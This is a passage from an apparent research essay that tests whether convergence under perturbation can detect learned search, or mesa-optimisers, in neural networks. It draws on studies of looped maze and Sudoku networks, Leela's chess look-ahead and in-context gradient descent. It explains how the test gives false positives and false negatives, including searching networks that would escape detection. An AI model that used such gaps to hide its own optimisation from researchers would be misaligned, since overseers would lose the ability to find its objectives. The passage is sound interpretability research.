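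Competition would still not be enough to meet the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The strongest signal might suppress the weaker ones without the network representing how good each one is. Researchers would also need to find a score that the network calculates for every candidate by the same standard, and show that changing a candidate's score changes whether it survives. Patrawala and colleagues suggest tracing the computation and labelling its features automatically, which could be a first step. Until someone finds such a score and shows that it has this effect, "propose and reject" is an analogy and should not count as evidence of search.

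### How real the problem of false positives is

Whether ordinary transformers meet Flint's definition depends largely on how strictly we read it. If a disturbed state must return exactly to its original course, the evidence suggests that transformers often fail to meet the definition, because even small disturbances leave traces and information about them can spread to other token positions.

If the target set includes every state from which the model makes nearly the same predictions, many trained transformers probably meet the definition for small disturbances. When Giglemiani and colleagues mixed one real activation with another in GPT-2 small, the predictions changed sharply only after more than about 40 per cent of the original had been replaced. Their measure may understate how much the predictions changed before that point. A model can meet this definition whether its later layers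 correct the disturbance or the last step makes it harmless. A definition that also required correction would be harder to meet, and only Patrawala and colleagues and, less conclusively, Hahami and colleagues have evidence that bears directly on it.

None of these experiments shows that the models weren't searching. But many of them use passages of only five or ten tokens, and GPT-2 small, for example, probably doesn't need to compare plans to continue a web passage that short. The false positives in the previous section were networks that someone could build. These results make it likely that a lenient version of the convergence criterion would also give false positives for networks that people already use.

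This problem is worse in practice because stable regions become sharper in larger and better-trained models, which are also the models that safety researchers are most likely to suspect of searching. A researcher who treated robustness to perturbation as a sign of search would find more of it in those models and might think the test was working, even if the robustness came only from better error correction. To check, a researcher could perturb the same model on two sets of prompts, one that requires planning several steps ahead and one that requires only recall, matched for the model's confidence in its answers. None of these studies makes that comparison, so there is no evidence yet that plateaus are wider when a model searches.

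## Looped networks, whose states do settle

A looped network fits Flint's definition better than an ordinary transformer does, because it applies one update rule for any number of steps and may receive its input at every step. Some looped networks also solve mazes and Sudoku puzzles, which people often solve by search. The convergence criterion should therefore be more likely to work for looped networks than for other networks.

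### Two methods for solving a maze

Imagine a corridor of four cells with the exit in the first. Each cell holds a number, which is a guess at its distance from the exit. The exit always holds 0, and at each step every other cell v replaces its number with

d(v) = 1 + min d(u),

where u ranges over the neighbours of v. Suppose the numbers start out as 0, 9, 0, 5. The updates give

0, 9, 0, 5 → 0, 1, 6, 1 → 0, 1, 2, 7 → 0, 1, 2, 3

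and further updates change nothing. The second cell is right after one update because it is next to the exit, and it stays right. The third cell is right after two updates and the fourth after three. In a larger maze, every cell within k steps of the exit is right after k updates, whatever the starting numbers, as long as none is negative. A value of −100 in the third cell would also disappear eventually, but this would take about 100 updates because neighbouring cells raise each other's numbers only slowly.

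This is plausibly optimisation on both definitions. The numbers reach the right answer from a huge range of starting values, and they do so by comparison, because the rule compares the lengths of the routes out through a cell's neighbours and keeps the shortest. Anyone in the maze can then leave by always stepping to the neighbour with the lowest number. But the same rule doesn't always converge. If a wall cuts the third and fourth cells off from the exit, each cell's new number is always 1 more than the other's old one, so both grow for ever.

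Dead-end filling is another way to solve a maze. It blocks any cell with at most one open neighbour, except the start and the exit, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the maze has only one route from start to exit, the cells that remain open are that route. The method never compares routes. If someone reopens a cell in a dead end, the method blocks it again, but it never reopens a cell blocked by mistake. If that cell is on the route, the cells on either side of it become dead ends, and the method blocks the rest of the route between the start and the exit.

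The convergence criterion seems to work on this pair, because the method that compares routes is much more robust than the one that doesn't. But an engineer could make dead-end filling just as robust by adding a rule that clears every mark and begins again whenever the start has no open neighbour. If someone blocks a cell on the route, the method eventually closes off the start, clears the marks and finds the route on the second attempt. With this rule, the method recovers from any set of marks, though it still never compares routes.

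### Maze networks that recover from disturbances

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained looped networks on 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on larger ones. Their best networks received the maze again at every pass. During training, they ran a network for a random number of passes, then trained it to reach the solution from the resulting state. These networks solved about 97 per cent of 59 × 59 mazes, compared with 83 per cent without the training from partial solutions. Networks that received the maze only at the start failed at this size.

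Bansal and colleagues then disturbed networks running on 13 × 13 mazes. In some runs they added random noise to the state after the first pass. In others they waited 50 passes, by which time the network had solved the maze, then set the whole state to zero, moved the exit two steps closer to the start, or swapped in a state from another maze. The networks that received the maze at every pass recovered each time. After a swap, they returned to the solution of the maze they were still receiving.

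These tests don't show which method the networks had learned. If a network was filling dead ends, setting its state to zero could clear its marks, and it would then start again. Moving the exit closer would leave two cells beyond it as a new dead end, which the method would block. Only the swap is evidence against plain dead-end filling, because the marks from the other maze would usually block the route, but dead-end filling with the extra rule would pass that test too. A better test would move the exit into a branch that dead-end filling would already have blocked, although the version with the extra rule would also recover from that.

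The networks were also stable on chess puzzles, where search is the natural method. Their accuracy held up as the number of passes grew, while the accuracy of the other looped networks fell sharply after about 70 passes. But Bansal and colleagues found the same stability in a task with no candidates to compare. Given a string of 0s and 1s, the network has to output 1 at each position where the number of 1s so far is odd, and 0 where it is even.

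A simple loop can do this. At each step, every position copies the previous answer of the position to its left and flips it if its own bit is 1. The first position always copies a 0. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the right answers are 1, 1, 0, 1. From the wrong answers 0, 0, 1, 1, the updates give

1, 0, 1, 0 → 1, 1, 1, 0 → 1, 1, 0, 0 → 1, 1, 0, 1.

The correct answers spread from the left-hand end, just as the correct distances spread from the exit, whatever the starting values. When Bansal and colleagues flipped one bit of the input after 50 passes, their networks corrected the output, and took less time if the bit was nearer the end of the string. The simple loop would do the same, because a bit near the end affects few later answers.

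### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) called this kind of recovery *path independence* and introduced a measure of it in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. A looped network is path independent on an input if its long-run behaviour is the same whatever state it starts from. The halving rule is path independent, but x ← x + 1 is not. On an input where a network is path independent, its basin of attraction therefore contains every state it could be in.

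To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues run a network on two inputs, then run it again on each input, starting from the other input's end state. The score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new end states for each input, so a score of 1 means that the swap did not change their direction. They also used an optimisation method to find starting states that would make a network fail. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 0.32 solved 87 per cent from its normal starting state and none from these starting states. A network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze in both cases.

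Path-independent networks also did better on problems harder than those they trained on, if they ran for enough passes. Anil and colleagues tested whether this link was causal by retraining 12 networks on the odd-or-even task. Starting half the training examples from random noise raised both path independence and accuracy. Penalising networks for reaching similar end states from different starts lowered both. Random starts might help accuracy in other ways, but the two results together make a causal link likely.

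Anil and colleagues found a similar link between path independence and accuracy when networks had to recognise blurred handwritten digits or copy numbers from the edges of a graph. Neither task requires a network to compare candidates, so path independence seems to be a sign that a network can make good use of extra passes, whether or not it uses them to search.

### Settling on ordinary text

Looped language models can also settle, even though most of the words they predict probably don't require search. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models on 256 school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They took the state after 128 passes as an estimate of the fixed point and measured how far earlier states were from it. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama with an added loop all settled quickly,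 but Ouro kept drifting.

The loops in these models contain several layers, and each layer settles on its own state, so the activations follow the same closed path on every pass. This fits Flint's definition if researchers compare states only at the same point in each pass, or count the whole path as the target set.

Blayney and colleagues found that the vast majority of tokens reached a fixed point, and they report that their conclusions also hold for tasks that don't need reasoning. A researcher who took settling as evidence of search would therefore have to say that these models search at almost every token. This is implausible, since a model might compare options at a few points in a mathematics problem, but hardly at every token.

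The time a token takes to settle might still be informative. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token in Huginn as settled once each further pass changes its state by less than 2 per cent. Some tokens needed many more passes than others, and later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. The model could be comparing alternatives at the slow tokens. But the odd-or-even loop also takes longer on longer strings, so slow settling may only mean that a calculation has many steps.

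Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, used the same fixed-point method for ordinary text and for puzzles. In their Attractor Models, a transformer first proposes an output, and a second, usually smaller network revises it until it almost stops changing. The models predicted the next word better than ordinary transformers. A version with only 27 million weights solved 91.4 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus and 93.1 per cent of a set of hard mazes. Knowing only that the output reached a fixed point is therefore not enough to tell whether the model was solving a Sudoku or finishing a sentence.

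Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also found that training moved the transformer's first proposal closer to the fixed point. By the end of training, they could remove the revising step with little loss of accuracy, and an ordinary pass through the layers could produce nearly the same state as the loop. Finding a network at a fixed point therefore doesn't show whether it worked towards the answer step by step or produced it almost at once. The transformer that makes the proposal might itself search within its layers, but the loop's convergence wouldn't be evidence of that.

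### Architecture and training as causes of settling

Looped networks can settle without any training, so settling does not require a learned algorithm. Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer looped networks with random weights. Most designs reached stable fixed points if they received the input at every pass, but none did if they received it only at the start. Ouro's design was unstable even with repeated input, which may help explain why the trained Ouro model also drifts.

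The state of one of the unstable designs grew without limit, so each update became smaller relative to the state, and the design seemed to settle when Blayney and colleagues measured cosine similarity.

A simplified description of the update explains why repeated input helps. Write the new state as

h_{t+1} = A h_t + B x + R(h_t, x),

where A and B are matrices and R stands for everything else the layers do. Without repeated input, A simply copies the old state, so this part of the update never reduces a disturbance. With repeated input, the network first mixes the state and the input through another set of weights. Blayney and colleagues prove that the usual random choice of those weights almost certainly makes A a contraction in the long run if the network is wide enough. In three trained models that this description fits, repeated multiplication by A eventually shrinks a disturbance to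 between 0.45 and 0.52 of its size at each pass. If we ignore R, these models do roughly what the halving rule does.

The training method matters as well. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* compares two ways of training a model that makes five passes. One method adjusts the weights by tracing errors back through all five passes, and the other traces them back through only the last two. When the models ran for 64 passes, the first model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by more than 25 per cent, while the second model's rose by at most 2 per cent. A plausible reason is that the second method can't train the early passes to prepare a state for later ones, so every pass has to improve whatever state it receives.

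Engineers can also train networks directly for stability. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, added a penalty that is large when small disturbances would grow from one pass to the next. After eight passes, the accuracy of the 1.4-billion-weight version of Ouro on GSM8K had dropped from its peak by 20.47 per cent without the penalty and 8.26 per cent with it. The peak was also higher with the penalty. Because the penalty measures only how disturbances grow, an engineer could apply it equally well to a network that searches or to one that follows a fixed rule.

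Despite these results, the learned algorithm may still affect whether and where a network settles. Ouro shows that a trained looped model need not settle, and the maze networks settled on right answers that no random network would find. But a researcher who sees a looped network settle should first check whether the same design would settle with random weights. If it would, the settling is only weak evidence of what the network has learned, though the state it settles on may still be very informative.

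### Stable answers that are wrong

The corridor rule has only one fixed point if every cell can reach the exit, so once its numbers stop changing, they must be right. A trained network has no such guarantee. Yang and colleagues trained small looped transformers to add four-digit numbers, then ran them for more passes than in training. In designs that normalise the whole state at the end of each step, the state stayed within bounds but settled at values that gave wrong sums. In designs that normalise only each layer's input, the state grew enormously and accuracy eventually collapsed.

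Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, studied right and wrong stable states in networks that solve very hard Sudokus and mazes with a single route. They measure how close a state is to settling by how much one more step would change it. If each step near a fixed point h* shrinks distances to at most a fraction c below 1, then

‖h − h*‖ ≤ ‖F(h; x) − h‖ / (1 − c).

If c is one half and the next step would change the state by 0.01, the state is at most 0.02 away from the fixed point. The inequality does not show whether h* represents the right answer, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a state can almost stop changing, which is evidence that it has converged, without this being evidence that it is correct.

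When they started their networks from many random states, they found that in some cases no stable state was right, in some both right and wrong stable states existed, and in others a right one existed but few starting states led to it. Running a network for more steps can't help once it has settled on a wrong answer, but restarting it from a different state might.

Huang and colleagues therefore changed the training to make right answers easier to reach. They started each training run from a random state and added a little noise at every step. These changes raised accuracy from 44.9 to 82.2 per cent on the mazes and from 84.8 to 86.4 per cent on Sudoku, with the same amount of computation as in training. When they allowed four times as many steps and ran each puzzle from 128 random starts, accuracy reached 93.0 per cent on the mazes and 99.8 per cent on Sudoku.

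Of the 128 results, they chose the one whose state was changing least at the end. This method became reliable only after the new training created a link between settling and being right. In the earlier network, the most settled run could be a worse guide than a majority vote, because some runs had settled firmly on wrong answers.

Choosing among the 128 runs is a search, because a program produces candidates, scores them and keeps the best. But the program does this outside the network, and it scores each run by how settled its state is, without checking the digits against the rules of Sudoku. The whole system would still search even if the network followed a fixed rule within each run.

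A network with separate weights in each of its 42 layers solved 93.8 per cent of the training Sudokus but only 2.6 per cent of new ones. A network that repeated two layers 21 times solved 32.6 per cent of new ones, so repetition seems to help a network learn a general method. Huang and colleagues also followed an earlier looped network through one puzzle. Its answer for one square kept changing between 2 and 6, and was 3 once, before it settled, a pattern they describe as "erase then retry".

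Trial and error could produce this switching, but so could a fixed rule that overshoots before it settles, without comparing the digits. The dataset rates each Sudoku by how much a conventional program backtracks when solving it. The network solved some of the hardest puzzles and failed on some easier ones, so it probably wasn't doing the same search as that program. It might have been doing another kind of search, or applying many local rules at once, such as filling in a square when only one digit fits.

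Huang and colleagues describe running the network for longer as an "adaptive search", partly because harder puzzles need more steps. On a set of 2,048 Sudokus, they allowed up to 1,024 rounds of updates but let the network stop once it predicted that its answer was right. It used 59 rounds on average and was 95.3 per cent accurate, compared with 96.1 per cent when it always ran all 1,024 rounds. This shows that puzzles need very different amounts of computation, but not that the network compares candidates, because a method that fills in forced digits one after another would also need more steps for some puzzles than for others.

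### States that keep moving

A network can have the right answer while its state is still changing. Anil and colleagues describe a path-independent network that solved 99.98 per cent of mazes while its state went round a cycle. When they replaced simple repetition with another method of searching for a fixed point, the state entered a different cycle and the network solved 99.97 per cent. A criterion that required a single final state would exclude this network, even though it solved almost every maze.

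Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, examined similar movement in two looped networks that solve puzzles. Near a solution, one part of the state in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model flips from one side of the fixed point to the other at each step, while the Hierarchical Reasoning Model spirals inwards. If the distance from the fixed point halves at each step, it becomes a thousand times smaller in 10 steps, but if it shrinks by only 10% at each step, this takes about 66. Park and Rusch show that other parts of the state, which would settle quickly on their own, can end up settling at the slower rate.

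In one test, removing the slow movement from the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model once the state was close to a solution made the rest of the state settle sooner and didn't change the answer. So part of the time a network takes to settle may have nothing to do with working out the answer. This is another reason not to treat slow settling as a sign of search.

Park and Rusch also designed a network in which certain rotations of the state have no effect on the answer. The state may keep rotating for ever, but it settles if we treat all rotated versions of a state as the same, so whether the network converges depends on what we count as a configuration. Park and Rusch also cite Kim, who found that looped transformers with the same design, training objective and accuracy can differ in whether they come to rest or keep moving. If so, two networks that are equally good at a task could differ in whether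 they meet the convergence criterion.

Suppressing the back-and-forth movement before the answer had become stable made the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model less accurate, so the network was using some of that movement to find the answer. It might have been comparing possible solutions or passing information between different parts of the puzzle. To find out, researchers would have to study what the state represents while it is still changing, not just measure where it ends up.

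## Networks and programs that search without settling

The convergence criterion can also produce false negatives, rejecting systems that do search. For safety researchers, these are worse than false positives, which waste some time. Someone who wrongly concludes that a network doesn't search may come to rely on it even though nobody has looked for its objective.

### Solvers with no path to disturb

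One commenter on Flint's essay objected that the definition depends on time. A system has to start outside the target set and enter it later, whereas an ordinary optimisation problem, such as "find the x that makes f(x) as small as possible", doesn't involve time. The commenter's example was a program that minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function by deriving a formula for its slope and solving algebraically for the point where the slope is zero.

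Suppose the function is 2x² − 12x + 5. Its slope is 4x − 12, so the program divides 12 by 4, returns 3 and stops. It has no running estimate for a researcher to overwrite. If someone changes the 4 to a 6 before the division, the program returns 2, and no later step corrects it. Without interference, the program finds the exact minimum, which gradient descent only approaches.

Flint replied that many apparently direct methods contain an iterative one. For example, a program that has to minimise x³/3 − 2x over the positive numbers can set the slope, x² − 2, to zero and find that the minimum is at √2. But it then has to calculate √2, and it may do this by improving an estimate step by step. If someone overwrites that estimate, the routine may well recover.

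The commenter answered that such a routine solves only a subproblem. Here it computes √2 and has no information about x³/3 − 2x. If someone changes the 2 to a 3 before the routine starts, it converges just as reliably on √3, which doesn't minimise the function. A researcher looking for convergence would find the routine and might mistake its target for the objective of the whole program. The commenter thought that a lot of reasoning uses iterative methods for small problems inside a larger procedure that isn't iterative. If AI systems reason this way, giving the inner routines the right objectives might not give the whole system the right one.

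Another commenter suggested reserving "optimise" for stepwise improvement and using "maximise" for finding the highest value by any means. This would preserve Flint's definition, but anyone worried about mesa-optimisers would then need a test for maximisers too.

The algebraic solver does not compare candidates, so it is a counterexample only if the criterion is supposed to detect optimisation in general. But the same commenter also mentioned an optimiser that tests many choices in parallel and selects the best. This is search on almost any definition, and a feedforward network could do it in a few layers. If four plans score 3, 9, 4 and 7, the network still picks the second plan when someone lowers its score, provided the score stays above 7. If the last plan had scored 8.9, lowering the best score by 0.2 would change the choice. This kind of search is least stable when the best candidates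 have similar scores. A researcher could reply that the choice then hardly matters, and widen the target set to include any plan that is nearly as good as the best. But that requires knowing how the network scores plans, which the test was supposed to help discover.

### A search that depends on one number

A search that takes several steps can be just as fragile. Suppose a program reads the numbers 3, 9, 4 and 7 in turn, stores the largest so far, and returns it at the end. The numbers are the candidates and their size is the objective. After two numbers, the stored value is 9. If someone overwrites it with 100, the program returns 100, because neither 4 nor 7 is larger. If someone overwrites it with 0, the program replaces 0 with 4 and then 4 with 7, and returns 7. At this point, only a stored value of 9 leads to the right answer, because the program won't read the 9 again.

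The program is much less sensitive to its starting value. It returns 9 whether its memory starts at −50, 0 or 8, and only a starting value above 9 spoils the result. Testing starting points alone would show a wide range of them leading to a single answer. Flint's clause about perturbations is not redundant here, because each step reads a different item. Before the program reads the second item, its memory can safely hold any number up to 9. The search becomes more fragile once the program has read that item, which is the best candidate, because its memory can then safely hold only 9.

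An engineer could fix this by having the program remember the *position* of the best item, look up its value again for each comparison, and keep cycling through the list. Whatever position someone wrote into its memory, one full pass would bring it back to the second item. The program would then meet the convergence criterion, although it would compare the same candidates by the same standard as before. The fix requires extra computation, and a network gains little from it if nobody overwrites its activations during training. Training might favour some correction of small errors, such as interference between features, but replacing 9 with 100 is a large error.

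### Robust results and brittle machinery

Flint's idea of duality, the extent to which one part of a system optimises another, helps explain this fragility. *The ground of optimization* gives the example of a self-driving car, which can cope with being in a different place on the road but not with changes to the memory that holds critical parts of its code. Similarly, if a robot helps a ball reach the bottom of a valley, flipping the sign of some of the robot's calculations could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

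In these examples, the machine optimises something outside itself. But when a network searches for a move or a plan, the candidates, their scores and the record of the best one so far are all activations inside the network. In the program that looks for the largest number, the remembered value is both the result being improved and the threshold that later candidates must exceed. A researcher who overwrites that value therefore disturbs both the thing being optimised and the process that optimises it.

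The full Leela chess engine has robust and brittle parts too. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a program outside the network that explores possible lines of play. The network suggests which moves to explore and estimates who will win from each position. The search gives more visits to moves that the network favours or that lead to good positions, and the engine plays the most-visited move. Sandmann and colleagues found that, given enough search, the engine finds the winning move even in puzzles where the network alone has discarded it, so the search can correct a bad first suggestion. But if the engine had time for only a few thousand visits and someone added a million to a losing move's visit count, it would play that move however badly the lines through it turned out.

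This engine clearly searches, but whether it recovers from a disturbance depends on which of its numbers someone changes. Together, the engine and the board recover from many disturbances, because the engine starts a new calculation whatever the opponent plays. Most of the difficulty with the definition comes from applying it to activations alone, since they contain the parts of a search that are easily disrupted.

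### Evidence of look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's network also plays well without the tree search, choosing each move in a single forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated whether the network considers future moves when it plays without search. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version didn't. Simple heuristics are less likely to solve these puzzles.

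Leela handles each of the board's 64 squares as a language model handles a token, so researchers can overwrite the activations for one square at one layer. Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*, copying activations from one run of a network into another. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with a piece added, then copied the activations for a single square from the second run into the first. They selected alterations that had a large effect on Leela's choice but a small effect on the weaker network's.

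In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook doesn't reach h4 until the third move. In the middle layers, they did. Across all the puzzles, patching the layer 10 activations for the third move's destination square lowered the *log odds* of the right first move (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

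Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that one attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting all 4,095 of the head's other weights to zero. Other heads follow the legal moves of a particular piece. Stopping the heads for the piece that makes the third move from reading its new square, while leaving its route to that square intact, lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer solutions. Jenner and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts a fact from activations. It identified where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

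This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but a network can look ahead along one line of play without comparing it with any other. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for comparison. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines and reports that Leela considers more than one. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though the probe was much less accurate for moves that far ahead.

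The mechanism seems to vary with the position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues singled out matters most when the opponent replies by capturing on the square the first move landed on, and much less in other three-move puzzles. Cruz found further differences between positions that soon end in checkmate and those that don't. A single general search procedure would not obviously need such specialised parts. Leela may combine some comparison with many heuristics for particular situations, so it is a likely rather than certain false negative for the convergence criterion.

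### What happens to an overwritten plan

Activation patching is a state perturbation, so these experiments also provide some evidence about the convergence criterion. Patching the third move's square sharply lowered the probability of the first move, so Leela's later layers do not always restore the original answer. Cruz reports that corrupting the squares for one line of play often made Leela choose the other line. In these cases the network's output changed with the new information instead of returning to the original choice, which counts against the network under the criterion.

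But the same results are the main evidence that Leela looks ahead. Researchers show that a network uses a representation by changing it and finding that the output changes, while the convergence criterion requires the output to stay the same after such a change. The two requirements conflict in a feedforward network, because the more strongly a stored plan determines the output, the worse the network will do when an experimenter overwrites that plan. A looped network could meet both, since a disturbance can change its next few steps without changing its final answer.

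The patching results don't measure how robust Leela is in general, because Jenner and colleagues selected alterations to which it is especially sensitive. The smaller effects on other squares aren't good evidence of error correction either, because the two boards differ so little that the activations for many squares may have been almost the same in both runs. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on puzzles that Leela gets wrong, the effect of patching the third move's square declined after layer 11, as the information moved to the first move's square. A researcher who overwrote the third move's square in a late layer might therefore conclude that the network had recovered from the change, when it was no longer using that square.

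A direct test would overwrite the plan and then check whether it returns. For example, researchers could replace the layer 8 activations for the third move with those for a different line, then use a probe at layer 11 to check whether Leela represented the old move, the new one or neither. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Sandmann and colleagues ran this test. They measured how their interventions changed Leela's choice of first move, which doesn't show whether an overwritten plan returns.

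Even then, the result could be hard to interpret. If the old plan returned, Leela might have compared the two plans and rejected the new one, or it might have recalculated the old plan from the rest of the board without comparing the two. If the new plan stayed, Leela might never compare plans, or it might have finished comparing them before the intervention, like the program that has already read the 9. Researchers could learn more by planting a better plan in some runs and a worse one in others. A network that was still comparing plans should tend to keep the better one and drop the worse one, while a network that only corrected errors should treat both the same way.

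### Good moves that appear and disappear

Leela doesn't seem to settle gradually on a move, even when undisturbed. Sandmann and colleagues read off its top-ranked move at each layer for one puzzle. Queen moves ranked highest at first, then captures, then checks by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The correct knight sacrifice ranked first only at the end.

They also compared each layer's ranking of all the legal moves with the final ranking, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The measure stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only in the last few. The preferences were about equally concentrated throughout, so Leela was reordering the moves rather than steadily narrowing them down. In a tournament between players that each used a different layer's moves, the rating rose only from 993 at layer 5 to 1,082 at layer 10,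 but the whole network reached 2,268.

Some of this apparent disorder may come from the method. Sandmann and colleagues read the intermediate layers with the network's normal output stage, and early layers might hold useful information in a form that this stage can't decode. The state could be approaching its final value by some other measure. But a researcher who tracked the preferred move, expecting it to settle early, would conclude that very little was happening until near the end.

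Leela departs even more clearly from convergence in the puzzles where it ranks the winning move first partway through its computation but not at the end. In 63.4 per cent of these puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, and only the final feedforward step displaced it. If the target set is the winning move, Leela reaches the target and then leaves it without any outside disturbance. Leela would always reach the target if the target set were defined as whichever move it ranks first at the end.

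The look-ahead in these puzzles still had an effect. Sandmann and colleagues took the cases where patching had revealed look-ahead and the winning move ranked first just before the last layer. In 29.9 per cent of them, the winning move lost first place when they set to zero the one attention weight that carries information back from the third move. Leela also has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0 per cent of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move Leela had preferred. So Leela could recognise the better position once it was on the board, but it didn't use that estimate to choose its move. The search definition requires selection by a score, which is missing in these puzzles even though look-ahead is present.

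### Plans that grow back in Sokoban

The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied is a more promising case for the criterion, because its loop gives it several chances to repair a plan before each move. It also seems closer to search than Leela, since the routes it builds for the boxes compete with one another. Sandmann and colleagues cite this work and a Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues as showing that the planning circuits inside such networks affect their behaviour.

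The mechanism Taufeeque and colleagues describe suggests that the network would pass a test of recovery after some disturbances and fail it after others. If someone erased one square in the middle of a route, the remaining parts might grow towards each other and fill the gap. If someone strengthened a rival route enough, that route might suppress the original one, and the network would then follow the new plan.

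These are predictions from the mechanism, and an experimenter would have to check how often erased routes grow back and how strong a planted route must be to survive. Once the network has pushed a box against a wall, it may also be unable to return to the old route, even if its activations recover perfectly. A fair test would therefore have to compare plans before the next move as well as the final box positions.

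### Gradient descent that doesn't recover

The last kind of evidence concerns networks that learn from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. Jenner and colleagues cite work by Akyürek, von Oswald and others showing that networks can learn to run learning algorithms. Some of these researchers argue that transformers do something close to gradient descent during a forward pass. A network that does this need not meet the convergence criterion, even though gradient descent is Flint's own example of an optimising process.

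Suppose the input contains two examples, in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and the network has to say what goes with 3. An ordinary program could assume that y = wx and find w by gradient descent, starting from 0:

w ← w + 0.1 · Σ (y_i − w·x_i) · x_i,

where the sum runs over the two examples. The value of w goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches 2. The prediction for 3 is three times as large, so it goes from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and approaches 6. If someone overwrites w with 10 after the first step, the next values are 6, 4 and 3, and w still approaches 2.

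A transformer whose positions can all read one another, as Leela's can, could make the same predictions without ever storing w. Each example's position would hold the remaining error r_i for that example, and the last position would hold a running prediction p. At the start, the errors are 2 and 4, and p is 0. Each layer calculates s = Σ r_i·x_i and makes two updates:

p ← p + 0.1 · s · 3
r_j ← r_j − 0.1 · s · x_j

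In the first layer, s is 2 + 8 = 10, so p rises to 3 and the errors fall to 1 and 2. In the second layer, s is 5, so p rises to 4.5. These predictions match the program's exactly. Attention suits this calculation because it adds up information from several positions with different weights.

If someone overwrites p with 10 after the first layer, the later layers still add 1.5, 0.75 and so on, because they calculate these amounts from the examples' errors, which haven't changed. With enough layers the additions total 3, so the prediction approaches 13 instead of 6, and the whole disturbance of 7 remains. If someone sets the two errors to zero instead, the later layers add nothing and the prediction stays at 3. The ordinary program recovers because it uses the original examples at every step. The transformer has replaced the examples with their remaining errors, so its later layers have no way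 to detect when those errors are wrong.

Without disturbance, the two systems carry out the same gradient descent, but only the program meets the convergence criterion. The transformer's failure is a false negative for search only if gradient descent counts as search. Either way, a process can follow gradient descent step by step and still fail the test Flint based on it, depending on which quantities the process stores.

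It is unclear how closely trained transformers follow a scheme like this. Akyürek and colleagues trained a probe on the residual stream to recover the rule behind the examples, with some success, apparently more in later layers. Others don't think this kind of evidence establishes that transformers perform gradient descent. Jenner and colleagues note that many studies of this type rely on behaviour and don't examine the mechanism.

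A network can match the results of gradient descent without following the same steps. Garg and colleagues reported in 2022 that a 12-layer transformer could learn a small neural network from examples in its input about as well as 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Twelve layers can't carry out 5,000 steps in sequence, so the transformer must have used a shorter method.

For simple problems like the one above, researchers who could locate the running prediction in a trained model could overwrite it and measure how much of the change reached the output. If all of it did, the model would be keeping a running total, as in the worked example. If the change shrank from layer to layer, the model would be comparing its prediction with the examples again. Both results would be compatible with gradient descent.

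## Repairs that test more kinds of disturbance

Most of the experiments described so far disturb a network by displacing its state. A system that searches ought to cope with other changes too. A person looking for the way out of a building can find a way around a locked door, head for a different exit if asked, and do the same in a building they have never visited. Someone who wants to keep the convergence criterion could add requirements like these, hoping that only systems that search will meet them.

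### Obstacles

When a barrier blocks the valley, Flint's robot lifts the ball over it, whereas a ball alone would stay stuck. This suggests requiring a system to reach its target even when it must first move away from that target.

Suppose a walker in a maze stands one cell below the exit, with a wall in between. The way round is one cell left, one up and one right. The straight-line distance to the exit goes from 1 to 1.41, back to 1, and then to 0, so the walker has to get further away before it can get out.

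Now someone paints an arrow on the floor of every cell, pointing along a route to the exit. A walker that follows the arrows gets round every wall and reaches the exit from any starting cell, even if someone moves it to another cell on the way. It never considers more than one route. Whoever painted the arrows may have compared routes, but only before the walker set out.

A neural network can follow painted arrows too. Take a maze of five rows of five cells and a looped network with 25 activations, one for each cell. The activation for the walker's cell is 1 and the rest are 0. Each pass multiplies this state by a matrix:

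h_{t+1} = W h_t.

Each column of W represents a cell and contains a single 1, in the row for the cell its arrow points to. The exit's arrow points to the exit itself. Wherever the walker starts, it reaches the exit within 24 passes and stays there. If someone overwrites its position, it sets off again from the new cell. The network passes the obstacle test while storing only 24 arrows, which take up 48 bits.

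The test can also reject a system that does search. A program might score each neighbouring cell by its straight-line distance to the exit and move to the best one if it is closer than the current cell. In the example above, this program never moves, because it looks only one step ahead. A real ball, which does no search, can pass an easy version of the test if it is going fast enough to roll over a low ridge.

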